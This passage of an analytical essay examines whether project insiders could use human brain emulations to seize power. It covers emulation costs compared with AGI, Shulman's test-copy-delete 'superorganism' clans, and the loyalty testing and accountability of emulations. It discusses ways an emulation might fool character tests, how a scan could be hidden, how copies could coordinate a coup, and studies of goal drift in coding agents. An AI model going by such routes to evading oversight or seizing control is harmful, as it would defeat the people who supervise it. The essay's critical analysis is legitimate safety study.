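Dearnaley also considers the hope that virtual dictators would be content with virtual palaces. But people who want power generally want it over others, and dictators almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. Well-meaning emulations could face the same problem. A team that had forcibly shut down rival AI projects would have enemies, and so a reason to delay handing back control.

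Dearnaley concludes that uploading people before anyone has aligned a superintelligent AI would be more dangerous than developing AI without uploading. As a remedy, he proposes a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest emulation. If such a system is necessary, the plan to upload alignment researchers first is circular, because the project would need aligned AI before it could safely run the researchers who are supposed to help create it.

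The best reply came from a reader, who asked what humanity should do if it is stuck on alignment while uploading and rogue AGI are both possible. Experimenters could read and change every part of an emulated brain and draw on existing neuroscience. By editing, monitoring and controlling the emulation, they might get something much better aligned than a relatively unknown artificial neural network. The reader called this dystopian but would accept it if human survival depended on it.

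The comparison with AI is fair. An emulation can have moral flaws and still be safer than an AI with alien aims, and Dearnaley agrees that most people have a conscience and are less badly misaligned than an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The reply is weaker on editing. Whoever edits an emulation decides what it wants, and the editors would be project insiders, so outsiders would have to trust them instead. Heavy editing would also undermine the reason for choosing a trustworthy person, since the result might no longer have that person's character.

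Repeated resets and forced editing of emulations also raise a moral problem. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that a morally acceptable course of AI development should avoid both creating unaligned AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration. These aims conflict sharply here, because an emulated person has about as good a claim to moral consideration as any software could. These measures might make the emulation safer for others, but hardly anyone would accept their use on a biological colleague. They could also give a previously loyal emulation a motive to rebel. Dearnaley expects emulations to resent being treated as slaves or second-class citizens, just as other people would.

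### Finding trustworthy people and holding them to account

The case for going first therefore depends on having a way to identify people who would remain trustworthy with this much power. Colleagues can look at a candidate's past behavior, but no candidate has been in a comparable position. There may also be few suitable candidates. A commenter on davidad's plan expected few people to volunteer for a destructive scan, and thought that those who did would be deeply atypical and potentially dangerous fanatics. Others replied that astronauts and mountaineers accept grave risks for things they care about, and that people who are already dying might volunteer. These replies make it plausible that a project could find volunteers, but those volunteers would also need to be good at alignment research and safe with power.

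Emulation would allow a character test that nobody can run today. A project could start an emulation from the same saved state many times, put it in a different situation each time, and observe what it did. The emulation would not remember earlier tests, so it could not learn from them what the testers were looking for. Salamon suggested using such tests to fit people very carefully into roles, but recognised that moral objections might prevent it. She compared the resulting system to a panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch any inmate at any time.

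Even a long series of successful tests would leave considerable doubt about an emulation's loyalty. If an emulation behaved well in 300 independent tests, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of betrayal would still be about 1%. Over centuries of subjective time, a large group of emulations could face far more than 100 real opportunities to betray the project. It would also be hard to simulate the most important situation, in which the emulation could take power and nobody could stop it. An emulated insider would know how the project tests people and might suspect that any such opportunity was staged. Good behaviour in the test would then be weak evidence of what the emulation would do with a real opportunity.

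Because testing could fail, people outside the group would need some way to hold the emulations accountable afterwards. Dearnaley proposes that all emulations of one person, and the original if still alive, should share a single vote. This would stop a group of copies from winning elections by making more copies, but it wouldn't restrain a group that ignored elections. Spreading the project over many institutions might help more. A participant in the dialogue on davidad's plan expected the scanning to require an international consortium with 10 to 100 sites. No single laboratory would then control whose brain was scanned, although the finished emulations could still end up in one data centre under one administrator.

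Human overseers would also need time to understand what the emulations were doing, which conflicts with the original reason for uploading them. If the overseers could review the work once a day and wanted a review every subjective month, they would have to limit the emulations to about 30 times human speed. Salamon's four-year lead would then yield 120 years of research instead of 4,000.

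## The case that emulations would come too late and cost too much

Insiders could use emulations to seize power or to solve alignment only if the emulations arrived early enough and did enough work to make a difference. Sceptics doubt both, because they expect AGI to arrive first and do the same work for a small fraction of the cost.

The most detailed version of this argument was published in 2026, and the news aggregator PulseAugur credits it to the username djbinder. A forum profile with the same username belongs to a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who has a doctorate in physics. Most of the technical inputs come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The ideas and main text are largely djbinder's own, but an AI model wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed cost estimates, so the arithmetic needs checking.

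### Why AGI would probably come first

Forecasts put human emulation in the 2040s at the earliest. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the survey, estimates that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. If that works, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

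Sandberg's 2014 simulation gave a 50% chance of human emulation by 2064, assuming it ever arrives, and only a 2.4% chance before 2040. These estimates depend on Sandberg's assumption that serious work on scanning would begin at a random time in the following 30 years.

djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Hanson, however, predicted in his book *The Age of Em* that emulations would arrive when AI was less than halfway to human-level abilities. In *Lena, or the road not taken* (2026), mishabelkin notes that AI is already automating report writing, programming and translation, and concludes that there will probably never be economic demand for simulated human brains.

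One reason to expect advanced AI before brain emulation is that AI developers can test most ideas on a computer, while emulation researchers have to work with tissue. Schons doubts that AI will speed up emulation very much, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, and many can go no faster than the chemistry allows.

Progress toward emulation could also help people build brain-like AI, but this effect would be tiny according to the 2026 analysis. It attributes about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day.

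Spending on the scale of the AI industry's could also speed up emulation, but hardly anyone expects investors to put hundreds of billions of dollars into it before AGI arrives.

### What a human scan would take

Electron microscopes would map a human brain very slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that a ten-year scan would need about 30,000 of them, and they compare the necessary buildings to modern chip factories. Scanning even a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years, according to a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that Schons describes. Imaging the mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion at the prices of the time.

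Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. The best current version imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a one-year scan of a human brain would need 900,000 microscopes. Other light microscopes record 56 times as fast, though not yet sharply enough to trace every neuron. If engineers combined that speed with the necessary sharpness, about 16,000 microscopes would be enough, but manufacturers make a few hundred research microscopes of this general type a year.

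The scan would also need about 1,500 to 4,000 workers. Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks, each a millimetre across, and spend 1.5 to 2.5 hours on each. This comes to 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers for a year, including supervision and quality control. Building the microscopes would take another 500 to 2,000, and the parts would cost $1–2 billion. A three-month scan would need about four times as much of everything, including 64,000 microscopes.

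The appendix wrongly gives the width of each swollen block as 16 centimetres, which would make the tissue in process at any time fill 25 to 30 cubic metres. A one-millimetre block that swells to 16 times its width is only 1.6 centimetres across, so all the blocks in process would fill about 26 litres. The microscopes would still need a very large building, but the chemistry could fit in a fairly ordinary laboratory.

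### From AGI to the first human emulation

AGI would speed up some of the work. It could proofread the wiring map and choose better experiments, but it could not make cells grow or chemicals soak into tissue much faster. The analysis allows time for three steps:

- **Learning how neurons change, 3–12 months.** To discover the rules by which neurons change with experience, which a scan does not reveal, laboratories would grow human neurons for one to three months, stimulate them, and measure what changed. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many it would take.
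- **Testing on a mouse, 2–4 months.** The project would scan at least one mouse, emulate it, and compare its behaviour with that of real mice.
- **Scanning a human, 2–4 months.** This includes preparing the tissue and reconstructing the wiring.

These steps mostly have to happen one after another, and together they take 7 to 20 months. According to the analysis, the minimum is about six months if everything works the first time and the project spends around $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year is more likely.

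Even a year could be optimistic, because some errors would appear slowly. Antidepressants, sleep loss and small genetic differences all affect how people learn and feel, apparently by altering the same rules the laboratories would be trying to measure. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal for an hour and then gradually become, in the analysis's words, "effectively drunk or insane". A careful project would watch an emulation for months before trusting it. An insider in a hurry might skip this, but a plot that depended on the emulation's judgement would then be much riskier.

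### Why each emulation needs a data centre

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate hardware needs using a model in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and synapses can weaken with use and recover over a few seconds. Simulating a human brain at normal speed with this model takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, 98% of them for synapses. Roughly 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips can deliver that on this kind of work. (An *H100-equivalent* is the computing capacity of one such chip.) The model cannot form lasting memories, so the 2026 analysis doubles the computer memory required to allow for them.

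Much of this computing is unnecessary. The model updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would cut the total work by a factor of 10 to 50, even after allowing for inefficiencies.

The main constraint is then memory, because the chips have to hold the state of every synapse whether or not it is active:

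chips per emulation = memory for the brain's state ÷ memory per chip

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. Storing them at roughly 20 bytes each takes 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes), and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. Engineers might save memory by *pruning*, or deleting, the weakest synapses, but nobody has tested whether a pruned emulation would still behave like the original. The table shows the analysis's three cases, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

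| Case | Memory | H100-equivalents per emulation | Cost per hour | Emulations on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 25 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 50 |
| Heavy pruning | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 |

The hardware also limits how fast an emulation can run. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and after each step the chips have to exchange signals before any of them can continue. At five times human speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds. Computing takes about 11, which leaves nine for communication. At ten times human speed, the limit is ten microseconds, less than the computing alone takes. At 100 times, it is one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return. This hardware therefore could not reach Salamon's thousandfold speed-up.

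Even a fivefold speed-up looks optimistic on the appendix's figures. At human speed, the chips would have to move about 11 petabytes of synapse data in and out of memory every second. In theory, 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes a second, but the appendix's estimate for scattered data is only 10 to 30% of this, or 6 to 18 petabytes. A fivefold speed-up would require about 54 petabytes a second, or 27 if engineers had pruned half the synapses. The first emulations might therefore run at about human speed. Existing simulations are much slower. The 2024 Fudan model took 65 to 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

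### Fifty emulations for $17.5 billion

The analysis takes its chip numbers from AI 2027, a forecast published in 2025, which has the world's stock of AI chips growing from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Suppose insiders controlled 1% of that, or a million chips. They could run 50 emulations, and at five times human speed

50 emulations × 5 = the work of 250 people

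Renting a million chips at $2 an hour for a year costs $17.5 billion, or $70 million for each person's worth of work. A senior professional who charges $200 an hour costs about $400,000 a year. If the emulations ran only at human speed, the same money would buy the insiders the work of 50 people.

The chip count is a forecast and could easily be wrong. It also measures computing power, but the scarce resource is memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 7,000 of them could store a two-petabyte emulation. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. All 100 million chips could run only 5,000 emulations, which would do the work of 25,000 people, fewer than some companies employ.

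In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate is 10^15 operations per second, hundreds of times less than the analysis assumes even after its savings. About 15 H100s could do that much computing. If computing were the only limit, this lower estimate could undermine the result, because a million chips could run about 67,000 emulations.

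But 15 chips hold only 1.2 terabytes, or about a seventeenth of a bit per synapse, which isn't enough to record whether each synapse exists, let alone how strong it is. If the memory requirement doesn't change, the million chips still run 50 emulations. If engineers somehow stored each synapse in one byte, an emulation would need about 2,100 chips and the insiders could run around 470. Copies of one person could share the stored map of which neuron connects to which, but each copy would need its own record of synapse strengths, because these change with experience.

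Carlsmith was also asking how much computing a machine needs to perform tasks as well as a brain does, and such a machine need not reproduce any particular person. If 10^15 operations per second is enough, AGI could be very cheap to run, which makes emulations look even worse by comparison.

### Hiding the scan and competing with AGI

If these estimates are roughly right, a scan would be hard to keep secret. The project would have to order many times the world's annual production of research microscopes, and the makers of cameras and lasers would notice. It would also need thousands of staff and a data centre next door, since Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits of images per second, or five terabits per second with the best compression.

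Still, outsiders who know about a scanning facility may not know whose brain is inside, since insiders could swap the specimens. Hiding the emulation would be easier than hiding the scan, because a company with a million chips could run one emulation on 2% of them. Outsiders might also misjudge how close a project was to success. In Sandberg's model, if neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years of little apparent progress.

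The second consequence, which is worse for the insider's plan, is that whoever has AGI already has more labour than emulations could add. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy takes 8 to 16 chips. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the same chips could run 200 copies. A million chips could run either emulations that do the work of 250 people or at least 10,000 AI systems, each of which may work faster than a person.

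Emulations would have to offer something other than labour. An insider might trust copies of themselves more than AI systems that somebody else trained, and 50 trusted supervisors could be worth this price. djbinder doubts that this trust would be justified, because by then developers would have spent far more effort on testing AI systems and could see more of what happens inside them. This argument is plausible for an honest developer, but tests designed to make an AI safe for the public might make it less useful to an insider plotting a coup.

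### Replies to the cost argument

The objections that emulation would come too late and cost too much partly undermine each other. The cost estimates assume the hardware of about 2027, but if emulation arrives in the late 2040s, it will run on the hardware of that time. Zanichelli and colleagues note that NEC's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer in 2004, had 10 terabytes of memory, and that El Capitan, its counterpart 20 years later, has 540 times as much. If memory became 540 times cheaper over the next 20 years, a cost of $40,000 an hour would fall to about $75. This is only a rough guide because the two machines had different budgets, but it shows that high costs need not last. Eckersley and Sandberg preferred early emulation because hardware gets cheaper over time.

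The cost argument is therefore strongest if AGI comes soon and emulation follows within a year or two. If emulation comes decades later, the sceptics have to rely on AGI having arrived first, which is reasonable because better hardware would also make AGI cheaper.

Emulations might also become cheaper through *distillation*, which means training a smaller AI model to imitate a full emulation. According to the analysis, this might work for predicting a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but it is much less certain to work for predicting how their beliefs would develop over months or years. Training a model to do that might require running the full emulation through years of experience, which would cost about $350 million a year at human speed. Distillation also gives up the main advantage of emulation for a plot, because a model trained to imitate a person may behave unpredictably in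 unfamiliar situations, and seizing a state would be unfamiliar to nearly everyone.

A halt to AI development could remove the competition. If governments agreed to stop short of AGI, or soon after its first weak versions, emulation might become the main way to get more cognitive work out of computers, and many idle chips might be available for it. The analysis multiplies two guesses, a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and a 10% chance that the world would agree to a halt if they were, to get a 1% chance of both.

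The halt would also have to last until emulation was ready. If emulation takes a year and the halt has a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, it has only about a 35% chance of lasting long enough. But the one-year estimate assumes that AGI helps with the work. Without AGI, the halt might have to last for decades, until the dates that Schons and Sandberg forecast. Governments enforcing the halt would presumably inspect large data centres, which would make unauthorised emulations harder to run.

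The cost argument is weakest against leaders of AI companies who upload themselves after AGI, because they wouldn't need emulations to be cheap workers. One emulation would cost about $350 million a year to run, which a company that owned AGI could easily afford, and its AI systems could design the scan and organise the factory. Uploading could then help the leaders keep their power, for instance by letting them outlive their original bodies, but they would have gained that power mainly through AGI.

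## Would copies of one person act together?

An insider who wants emulations mainly because they trust copies of themselves needs those copies to keep working toward a common aim. The copies start out united, but their experiences differ from the moment they begin running. One might spend months deceiving the project's board while another rewrites code and speaks to nobody. Experiences like these, or modifications to a copy, can gradually change its aims, which is called *value drift*. If their aims drift far enough apart, the copies will become rivals who know all of the insider's secrets.

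### Testing, copying and deleting

Shulman's paper on superorganisms makes the main argument that a copy clan could prevent drift. The method has four steps:

1. Save an emulation's state when it is rested and working at its best.
2. Test the loyalties of copies of that state in staged situations, as Salamon also suggested, and watch the software directly.
3. Start as many copies of the tested state as there is work for.
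4. Delete each copy after a short time and start a fresh one from the same state.

No copy would live long enough to change its mind, so the whole group would keep the aims that the testers approved. The copies would also be productive, because each would work only while fresh. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times on tasks that take under about an hour. For longer tasks, one copy would learn what the job requires, and the group would save a new "snapshot" of that copy to work from.

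A ruler could use the method to staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with people who all think alike. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but the ruler could test the saved state on that order beforehand. There might even be enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents, though this would require far cheaper hardware than djbinder's estimates assume.

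Such a state would also be hard to deter. Shulman imagines a war in which striking first destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see those deaths as a disaster, but members of a superorganism might see them as routine deletion, because new copies could replace the dead as soon as there was hardware to run them.

The method works for any aim the saved state has. Shulman points out that the same police could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian one. They could also enforce treaties between two hostile states, each run by its own clan, by serving on inspection teams with copies from both. Every inspector could raise the alarm independently, and their messages would have to be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Resetting the inspectors afterwards would erase their memory of any military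 secrets they had seen, so each state could safely let them in.

### Who would accept deletion

The fourth step depends on copies that don't fight to stay alive. Shulman suggests two kinds of people who might not.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, rather than identity itself. On a view like this, deleting a copy made last night may be no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. *The Age of Em* predicts that emulations will generally think this way about copies that end after a short task.

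Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the survey asked only about a successor, whereas a copy facing deletion would have to see its siblings, who are living separate lives, as a continuation of itself.

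Other people might believe that deletion is death but accept it for a cause. Shulman writes that a soldier who would die once for a country might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up the soldier's projects and commitments.

Shulman expects evolutionary pressures to favour such clans. These pressures would come from competition, because self-sacrificing copies could do the same work with less hardware. But an insider's clan would act before any competition, so its members would just have the insider's existing views. An insider who chose a destructive scan would presumably believe that people can survive as software, but might still object to being deleted in favour of another copy.

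### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that he suspects Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file, which would take almost no resources to install in every part of a large system. Hanson doubts that values can be separated so easily from the rest of a mind. Parts of a system that adapt to different circumstances may also develop different values, and finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of resources.

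Hanson argues that people with identical values can still coordinate poorly. They may disagree about how to get what they want, or fail to tell each other what they are doing. In both nature and human organisations, successful groups enforce shared values on a small scale, such as within a team or firm, but much less across a nation.

Hanson also sees two drawbacks to Shulman's method. First, copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan that keeps returning to a single saved state would therefore innovate less, and a copy that is best at the average task may be much worse at each one than a specialist. Second, evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so selecting for even more loyalty would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

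Finally, Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop members of other clans from stealing from them or enslaving them, and applying them within a clan would cost little more.

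This is a strong reply to the claim that superorganisms would take over a whole economy, but a weaker one to the claim that they could carry out a coup. No court will enforce a contract to overthrow the government, so plotters have to rely on trust or fear, and shared values matter more to them than to a firm. They also need much less innovation, because a coup might take months rather than decades. Hanson concedes in a note added to the post that workers who are all copies of one trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better. He denies only that this would extend to a whole civilisation, which is far larger than a project with 50 emulations.

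The objection that copies may fail to coordinate still applies to plotters, who have to keep secrets and act at the right moment. Even if 50 copies all want the coup to succeed, their shared values won't help much if they disagree about when to start it.

### How often to reset

Resets also use up working time, because each fresh copy has to learn its job again:

share of time spent working = 1 − (training time ÷ time between resets)

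If a task takes two subjective weeks to learn and the clan resets its copies every four, the copies spend half their time training. If it resets them every eight, they spend a quarter. A hundred copies running at ten times human speed could do 1,000 person-years of work in a year, but only 500 would be useful with the shorter interval and 750 with the longer one. At that speed, four subjective weeks pass in less than three days, so somebody would have to reset each copy about 130 times a year.

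Longer intervals waste less time but leave more room for drift. They also make deletion harder to accept, because a copy that ends after eight weeks may lose a discovery or a friendship rather than just an hour of memories.

*The Age of Em* predicts that most work will go to copies that last a day or less, which Hanson calls "spurs". They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but what they learn from the work is lost. Spurs suit jobs that need little briefing, because a copy that needs four hours of it loses a third of a 12-hour workday. Copies made during a coup would need a lot of briefing.

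Shulman's snapshots avoid most of the retraining, since the clan can save a copy once it has learned the job and start the others from there. But a plot that needed 20 kinds of specialist would need 20 snapshots, and the clan would have to test the loyalty of each. Snapshots also let the copies' aims drift from the original person's again. If the clan saves a new state every month from whichever copy has learned the most, then after a year all the copies still agree with each other, but they share the aims of someone who has spent a year plotting.

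How often a clan should reset depends on how fast its members' aims change, which nobody has measured in emulations. Human values seem fairly stable. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave AI models human personas and found that at most 6.4% of the personas shifted their values over a series of simulated conversations, in line with long-term studies of real people. But the paper does not claim that simulated conversations reproduce how human values change over time, and the people in the long-term studies were not planning a coup.

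*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives some support to the case for frequent resets. It tested whether AI programming agents would keep to their instructions under pressure, and found that accumulated context, meaning everything the agent had read and done so far, was one of three factors that contributed to drift. The other two were conflict between the agent's instructions and its own values, and pressure from people trying to persuade it. A copy of an insider could face both if colleagues begged it to stop.

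### Before a second clan exists

Hanson's confidence that emulations would not produce a single ruler also rests on the number of clans. In *The Age of Em*, about 1,000 clans earn most of the wages. Members of a clan trust each other more than families or identical twins do today, and they favour each other so strongly that firms and cities need strict policies against nepotism. Clans form shifting coalitions to control cities. If one clan tried to take over, hundreds of others would have the ability and the motive to stop it.

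None of this applies while the insider's clan is the only one. There are no other emulations to form a coalition with, and a rule against nepotism has no effect if every candidate for a job is a copy of the same person. Only biological humans could restrain the clan, perhaps with help from AI systems.

A second clan might not restore the balance quickly. Suppose the first clan doubles in size every month, which is a little slower than Hanson expects the emulation economy to grow. If a second clan started six months later at the same initial size and grew at the same rate, it would always be 1/64 the size of the first. If a shortage of chips stopped the first clan from growing, the second could catch up much sooner. Hanson's checks would therefore work best if several clans started at about the same time.

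### Evidence from twins and AI models

Identical twins are the nearest thing to copies that researchers can study. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The identical twins cooperated more often and more consistently than the fraternal twins.

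Identical twins may also be better at coordinating without talking. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, children aged 7 to 13 answered questions first individually and then while trying to match their partner's answers. The 53 identical pairs agreed more than the 85 fraternal pairs or the 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age.

These results are mildly encouraging for an insider, but they show very little about a coup. The twins played in pairs for small stakes, and cooperating more than fraternal twins do is far from always cooperating. Copies would be more alike than twins, since they share memories as well as genes. But they would also have more to fight about, because every copy would remember owning the same house and loving the same people, whereas twins grow up with separate names and belongings.

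Gwern's essay *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* speculates about large clans of genetically identical people. Gwern expects deep loyalty within each clan but also considerable disagreement, because genes have only a modest influence on political and religious values. Copies of one emulation would at least start with the same politics. Gwern also asks what would stop a clan of soldiers from launching a coup, but doesn't answer.

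Experiments on AI models come closer to exact copying. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma was to them. At 100% similarity, six of the nine cooperated every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated up to 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped as similarity rose further. The models mostly reasoned about their own payoffs and hardly ever about the players' combined payoff. Many concluded that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice, so cooperating was the best way to get cooperation, and selfish copies of a person might reason the same way.

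Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, and the paper's mathematics helps to explain why. Let b be the chance that each other player changes strategy if you do, n the number of players, and R the difference between the best and worst payoffs. If players reason in this way and none of them wants to switch strategy, each player's loss, compared with the best outcome in which everyone acts alike, is at most

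R × (1 − b^(n−1))

For exact copies, b is 1 and the loss is zero. If drift reduces b to 0.99, two copies lose at most 1% of R, but 100 copies could lose up to 63%. These are upper limits, but they suggest that a little drift matters far more in a large clan.

Believing that you are playing against a copy of yourself doesn't always make you more cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had AI models decide how many points to put into a shared pot, and falsely told some of them that they were playing against themselves. When both players were asked to prioritise collective welfare, the models that were told this gave less. When the instruction was to be selfish, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave more if they were told this. Most of these effects shrank to less than one point out of ten when the instructions were reworded, so they are poor evidence about how people would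 behave.

### When every copy wants to rule

In a prisoner's dilemma, the copies do well if they all make the same choice, but only one copy can be the ruler. If two copies each think "I should rule", they want incompatible things even though they have the same thought. A reader of *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that shared values might not be enough, because emulations who all believe that the individual comes first have the same values and still don't form a superorganism.

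Identical reasoning makes it harder for the copies to choose a leader. Suppose 100 copies have no way to tell themselves apart, and each decides at random whether to claim the leadership. They do best if each claims it with a probability of 1%, and even then there is only a 37% chance that exactly one does. Numbering the copies solves this. The insider could decide before the scan that copy 1 will lead, and might think this fair, not knowing which copy they would wake up as. But copy 57 would wake up with the same ambition that led the insider to plot, and under this plan it would not get to lead.

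Shulman's partial answer is that a person who is about to become two copies, and who cares equally about both, would want the copies to care equally about each other, and so has a reason to train or modify them until they do. This could work for an insider with time to experiment, but it means altering a person's ambition without damaging the drive and judgement needed for the plot. An insider in a hurry might have to rely on the copies' goodwill.

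In *The Age of Em*, clans of copies protect their unity by keeping members from arguing or competing with each other. They also bond better if members avoid meeting directly, but copies planning a coup together could hardly avoid that.

Resets would help the leader by removing any copy that had begun to resent its position. But if the clan also reset the leader, the leader would keep forgetting what was going on, and whoever controlled the resets would have the real power. If the clan didn't reset the leader, the leader would gradually change while the others stayed the same. It would change sooner if it ran faster than the others, and *The Age of Em* expects central rulers to be stronger among emulations partly because leaders can run faster than everyone else. A leader running ten times as fast as the other copies would live through ten months for each month of theirs, and could soon be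 the copy least like the person they had agreed to follow.

Rivalry between copies is a bigger problem for an insider who wants personal power than for one devoted to a party or a religion, because a believer can serve the cause from any position. AI systems trained to be loyal to one leader would not compete for the leader's place if the training worked. An ambitious insider might do best with very few copies, perhaps one ruler and some short-lived assistants, but would then have much less labour for seizing power.

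## Would insiders choose to go first?

Whether copies would cooperate or quarrel matters only if someone agrees to be scanned, and every known way to map a whole brain is fatal. A healthy insider who already runs a project has a lot to lose. The best reason anyone has offered for going first anyway is fear of the person who would otherwise do it.

This argument comes from the Extropians mailing list, where transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death) debated uploading between 1998 and 2000. They had no data to support their strong opinions, but they worked through many of the reasons an insider might have for hurrying or waiting.

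### Fear of coming second

In *Re: Transhumanity and "inhumanity"* (1998), a member who signed as den Otter argued that a dictator like Hitler who uploaded and expanded before anyone else could kill or enslave everybody without suffering for it, because he would no longer need soldiers or workers. Den Otter thought the leaders of corporations and government agencies would probably get the technology first. Another member, Randall Randall, objected that the rich and powerful don't spend much time in laboratories. Den Otter replied that they pay security staff to watch the scientists, and that few scientists would think of using the technology on themselves. Den Otter gave the example of the first atomic bomb, which the government had let its builders handle only under strict supervision.

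Randall (1998) thought the bomb was a poor comparison, because engineers could hardly have built more bombs in secret and bombs do not make more bombs. This is a good objection, since emulations are easy to copy. Randall also doubted that scientists were more likely than other people to hand over power meekly.

Den Otter eventually concluded that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or an executive uploaded first. Someone with full access, enough intelligence to see the potential and enough nerve would do it, and everyone else would then be at that person's mercy. Den Otter thought the only good solution was to "be the first, or at least among the first".

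The argument needs only one willing insider. If each of 20 insiders independently had a 10% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one was willing would be 88%. The chance of an actual attempt would be lower, since a willing insider would still need help. More worryingly, people with no wish to rule anyone might also hurry to upload themselves because they expect somebody else to.

The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross (1999) considered this fear paranoid. Stross expected computing power to be plentiful at first, so early emulations would have no reason to harm anyone over resources, perhaps for many years. But if each emulation needs a large data centre, as djbinder estimates, emulations would compete for hardware from the start.

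In a post that Yudkowsky (1999) quoted, another list member, Max More, wrote that total control would be undesirable "even if it were me", because even superintelligent beings should benefit from cooperation. den Otter could not imagine why a being that could expand its own mind at will would need peers. Insiders who agreed with More would be less tempted to seize power but would still have reason to fear a colleague who agreed with den Otter.

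### Who an organisation would pick

Eliezer Yudkowsky was den Otter's main opponent. He later became known for warning about superintelligent AI, but at the time he wanted to build it as soon as possible. In March 1999, Yudkowsky predicted that the huge organisation that was first able to upload people would be far more likely to choose an altruist who respected other people's goals. He suggested a list member, Lee Daniel Crocker. Yudkowsky thought that if den Otter somehow became rich enough to do it alone, somebody would get scared and bomb the laboratories.

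Another participant proposed questioning candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. den Otter (1999) answered that this would catch only bad liars and openly unstable people, that candidates could bribe the investigators, and that the rich and powerful would have no reason to submit. Even a sincere altruist's ethics, den Otter added, might change unpredictably after uploading. Later that day, Yudkowsky wrote that neither he nor Crocker would dream of doing anything irrevocable until they were intelligent enough for their starting opinions not to matter.

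Yudkowsky's prediction is plausible for a project that chooses its first upload openly, since its funders and the public would object to an obvious tyrant. It is less convincing if the people choosing are candidates themselves. The organisation might also pick an admirable person for the official first upload while an administrator quietly prepared another upload.

### Suicide volunteers and the second wave

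Yudkowsky's other argument for waiting was that the first people to upload would take most of the risk. In a July 1999 post, he wrote that if they turned out to be charitable, it would be much safer to join the second wave. The first wave would be more like "suicide volunteers", especially because a rough, destructive scan would probably arrive before a perfect, harmless one.

den Otter's answer was that others could take the risk. The project would start with animals and then test the procedure on humans, preferably people who did not grasp the full potential of being uploaded. In August, den Otter suggested that keen gamers might line up to enter the ultimate game. After uploading, an insider could try out each improvement on slow-running copies before adopting it. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed.

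Using people who don't understand what they are volunteering for would be indefensible, but the proposal clarifies what a calculating insider would want. Such an insider would wait until patients or volunteers had shown that the procedure works, then try to be the first person whose emulation controls its own copies and computers. The first dangerous emulation could therefore be a project's tenth overall.

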